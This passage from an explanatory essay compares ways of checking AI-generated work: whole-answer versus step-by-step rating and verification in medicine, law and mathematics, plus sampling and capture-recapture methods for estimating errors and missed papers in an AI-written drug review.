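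The gain in agreement on correctness is less certain than it looks, because the agreement measure tends to be high whenever nearly everything gets the same rating, and the physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct. Raters can also agree on a wrong rating. Still, rating by sentence seems to have removed a bias against short answers. The doctors' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. An older study of long summaries, *LongEval* (2023), also found better agreement on parts than on wholes, although both methods ranked the summarising systems similarly.

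Whole-answer judging clearly outperformed point-by-point scoring in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed them. Each lawyer scored the documents for some tasks against a rubric, a list of points that legal experts had written for that task, and for other tasks compared two whole documents and chose the better one.

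The comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score, so ranking three documents took roughly 6 minutes with comparisons and 14 with rubrics. All eight model judges tested also did better with comparisons.

One reason is that documents of different intended quality got the same score on a rubric item about three quarters of the time. Another is length, because the better documents were usually longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the comparisons would be right roughly 56% of the time, not much better than the rubrics. This adjustment may remove too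 much, since a more thorough legal analysis often needs to be longer.

Comparing two documents also doesn't show whether the better one is good enough to use. If the drug reviewer had ten minutes to choose which of two AI-written reviews to start from, comparing them whole would probably be the best use of that time. But she would have to check the figures themselves to know whether a review got them right.

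### Whole answers or parts, when models do the checking

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairly direct comparison in mathematics and measures the computation used. Its method rejects a proof as soon as any of several model checks finds an error. In one version, every check covers the whole proof. In the other, the first check covers the whole proof, the next two cover a half each, the next four a quarter each, and so on. The rough checks catch obvious errors early, so the model runs detailed checks only on proofs that pass the rough ones.

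Huang and colleagues used both versions to guide Gemini 3 Pro Preview as it repaired its own proofs of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 17 out of 42 using about 1.31 million tokens with 12 whole-proof checks per round, and 22 using 0.99 million with checks of progressively smaller parts. The difference in scores is weak evidence because four of the five extra points came from a single problem, but they also found the progressive version more efficient on three sets of proofs with known verdicts.

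On 300 graded proofs, the progressive method raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 68% with a single whole-proof check to 84%, but its false alarm rate also rose from 8% to 14%. When the researchers examined 20 of the false alarms, they found that ten pointed to serious errors the human graders had missed. Because the method was scored against those graders' judgments, it was better than its score suggested. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 false alarms were nonsense.

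*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested 21 research-level proofs, ten of them flawed. Its step-by-step method requires a model to write out the details behind each step and give a proof or a source for every outside theorem it uses. If the model can't complete a step, the proof doesn't pass.

| Method | Verdicts right, out of 21 | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
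|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 16 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 15.3 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, details of every step | 18 | 0 | 3 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The strictest method accepted no flawed proof, but it rejected valid ones that relied on unstated conventions of their field. Sun did not give the methods equal computation. He reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps in the whole proof. He suspects that Gemini had seen material about these problems in training. If it hadn't, the wording of the request mattered more than the size of the pieces.

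Outside mathematics, whole-answer checking often does better. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a common procedure to train checkers to choose among several solutions. Some checkers judged each step and others the whole solution. Some wrote a critique before giving a verdict, while the rest gave only a score. In mathematics, the score-only checkers worked better when they scored each step. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the most reliable checker wrote a critique of the whole solution.

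Lee and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that another model had labelled the steps in these subjects, often wrongly, while the right final answers were known. The second is that errors in scoring steps accumulated as solutions got longer, and a checker that stopped at the first wrong step rejected solutions that later corrected it. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because filtering left the whole-solution critic with about 172,000 training examples and the step critic with about 94,000. The task also favoured whole-solution checking, since a solution counted as good if its final answer was right.

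Small budgets favour a direct approach too. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 finance questions under fixed limits on price-weighted tokens. One system answered directly. The other planned its searches, answered, and then had a program check the arithmetic and citations. At 1,000 tokens, the direct system was right 18% of the time and the other 0.1%, because planning used up the tokens it needed to answer. At 1,500 tokens, the system with planning and checking was ahead, with 24% right against 20.6%, and at 42,000 it was right about 44% of the time against 40%. The experiment tested answering questions rather than reviewing answers, but a reviewer with 20 minutes faces the same difficulty if designing the sub-questions takes 15.

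Splitting can also save work when it makes each piece easier to process. In *StepProof* (2025), translating grade-school solutions into formal proofs one step at a time took 38.9% less time than translating them whole, and the pass rate on the first attempt was 15.1% higher.

None of these experiments tests which approach gives an AI the strongest reason to be truthful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a benchmark for this that could in principle compare all three, but their trial, on 100 grade-school problems, covered debate and consultancy, not decomposition or sampling.

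### Using the three together

The approaches work better together because each supplies something that another needs. Decomposition turns the drug review into a plan and 495 sub-answers that can each be clearly judged right or wrong. A step checker can read all 495, and the reviewer then uses a random sample to measure how often the checker is wrong.

She should begin with the plan, because checking the rule and the margin takes minutes and could make the rest of the audit pointless. Then she must divide her ten papers between the ones the model flagged and a random draw from all 99. The table gives the chance of finding each kind of misreading, assuming the model shares the repeated mistake and so never flags it.

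| How she uses ten papers | Finds one of two isolated misreadings | Finds a misreading repeated in 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 19% | 98% |
| Only flagged papers | 91% | 0% |
| About five flagged, five at random | At least 91% | 84% |

Dividing her time is clearly the best choice unless she has good evidence that the model doesn't share the AI's mistakes. Using all ten readings on flagged papers would add little, since usually only about five are flagged. But five random papers are too few to measure the checker well. Even if all five entries are right, up to 45% of a long list could be wrong at the usual 5% cutoff. In the audit of 5,000 papers, she could read 300, and the random sample was large enough to correct the model's error count.

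It also makes sense to use scarce human labels to measure the step checker rather than to train it, since Fan and colleagues trained theirs without step labels. But their method needs known final answers, which drug reviews lack, so a developer might have to train the checker on another subject. That would make the reviewer's random sample more important.

### Papers that no judgment mentions

None of the three approaches finds a relevant paper that the AI left out, because a missing paper has no entry to sample, no reasoning to check and no sub-answers. The plan may show that the AI searched only one database, which is a reason to suspect omissions, but it doesn't show which papers the search missed.

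Omissions are common even in work whose steps are all correct. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from the user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. They found at least one wrong step in 57 of the proofs. Of the other 80, 24 (30%) were incomplete. *LeanSide* rarely accepted an incomplete proof. It could do this because a theorem states exactly what its proof has to establish, whereas a question such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't specify which papers a good answer must consider.

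People also find omissions hard to judge. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed least about whether an answer communicated the relevant risks. Agreement was 0.24 for whole answers and between 0.27 and 0.43 for sentences, depending on the scoring. A physician can notice a missing warning only if she thinks of it herself. The researchers suggest trying checklists of risks.

A more general remedy is to redo part of the task independently and compare the results. Before reading the answer, the physician could write down the warnings she would give, and a code reviewer could list the cases the code has to handle before opening it. The order matters because a person who has already read the work tends to think of what it contains.

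For the drug review, the part to redo is the search. Suppose the reviewer searches a different database with her own terms, without looking at the AI's list, and takes 20 relevant papers at random from the results. If 15 of them are among the AI's 99, the AI found about 75% of the relevant papers. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. The estimate is

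total relevant papers ≈ AI's papers × reviewer's papers / papers found by both = 99 × 20 / 15 = 132

About 33 papers are missing, which would bring the total to 132, but with only 20 papers to go on, the total could plausibly be anything from about 108 to 194. If none of the missing papers supports the drug, the 66 papers the AI marked yes are half of the 132 and no longer a majority. The reviewer already has five of the missing papers, so she can read those next. If all five found no effect, she should not rely on the AI's conclusion until someone has repeated the whole search.

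If all 20 had been on the AI's list, up to 14% of the papers her search can find might still be missing, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of entries. The method also assumes the two searches are independent. If both mostly find English-language papers in well-known journals, they will overlap too much, and the estimate of missing papers will be too low. Using another copy of the same AI for the second search would make this worse.

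Neither search can find unpublished trials. To check for those, the reviewer needs a list that researchers made before they knew the results. Many countries have registries in which researchers record a trial before it begins. She can draw 20 completed trials of the drug from a registry and look for each one in the AI's table.
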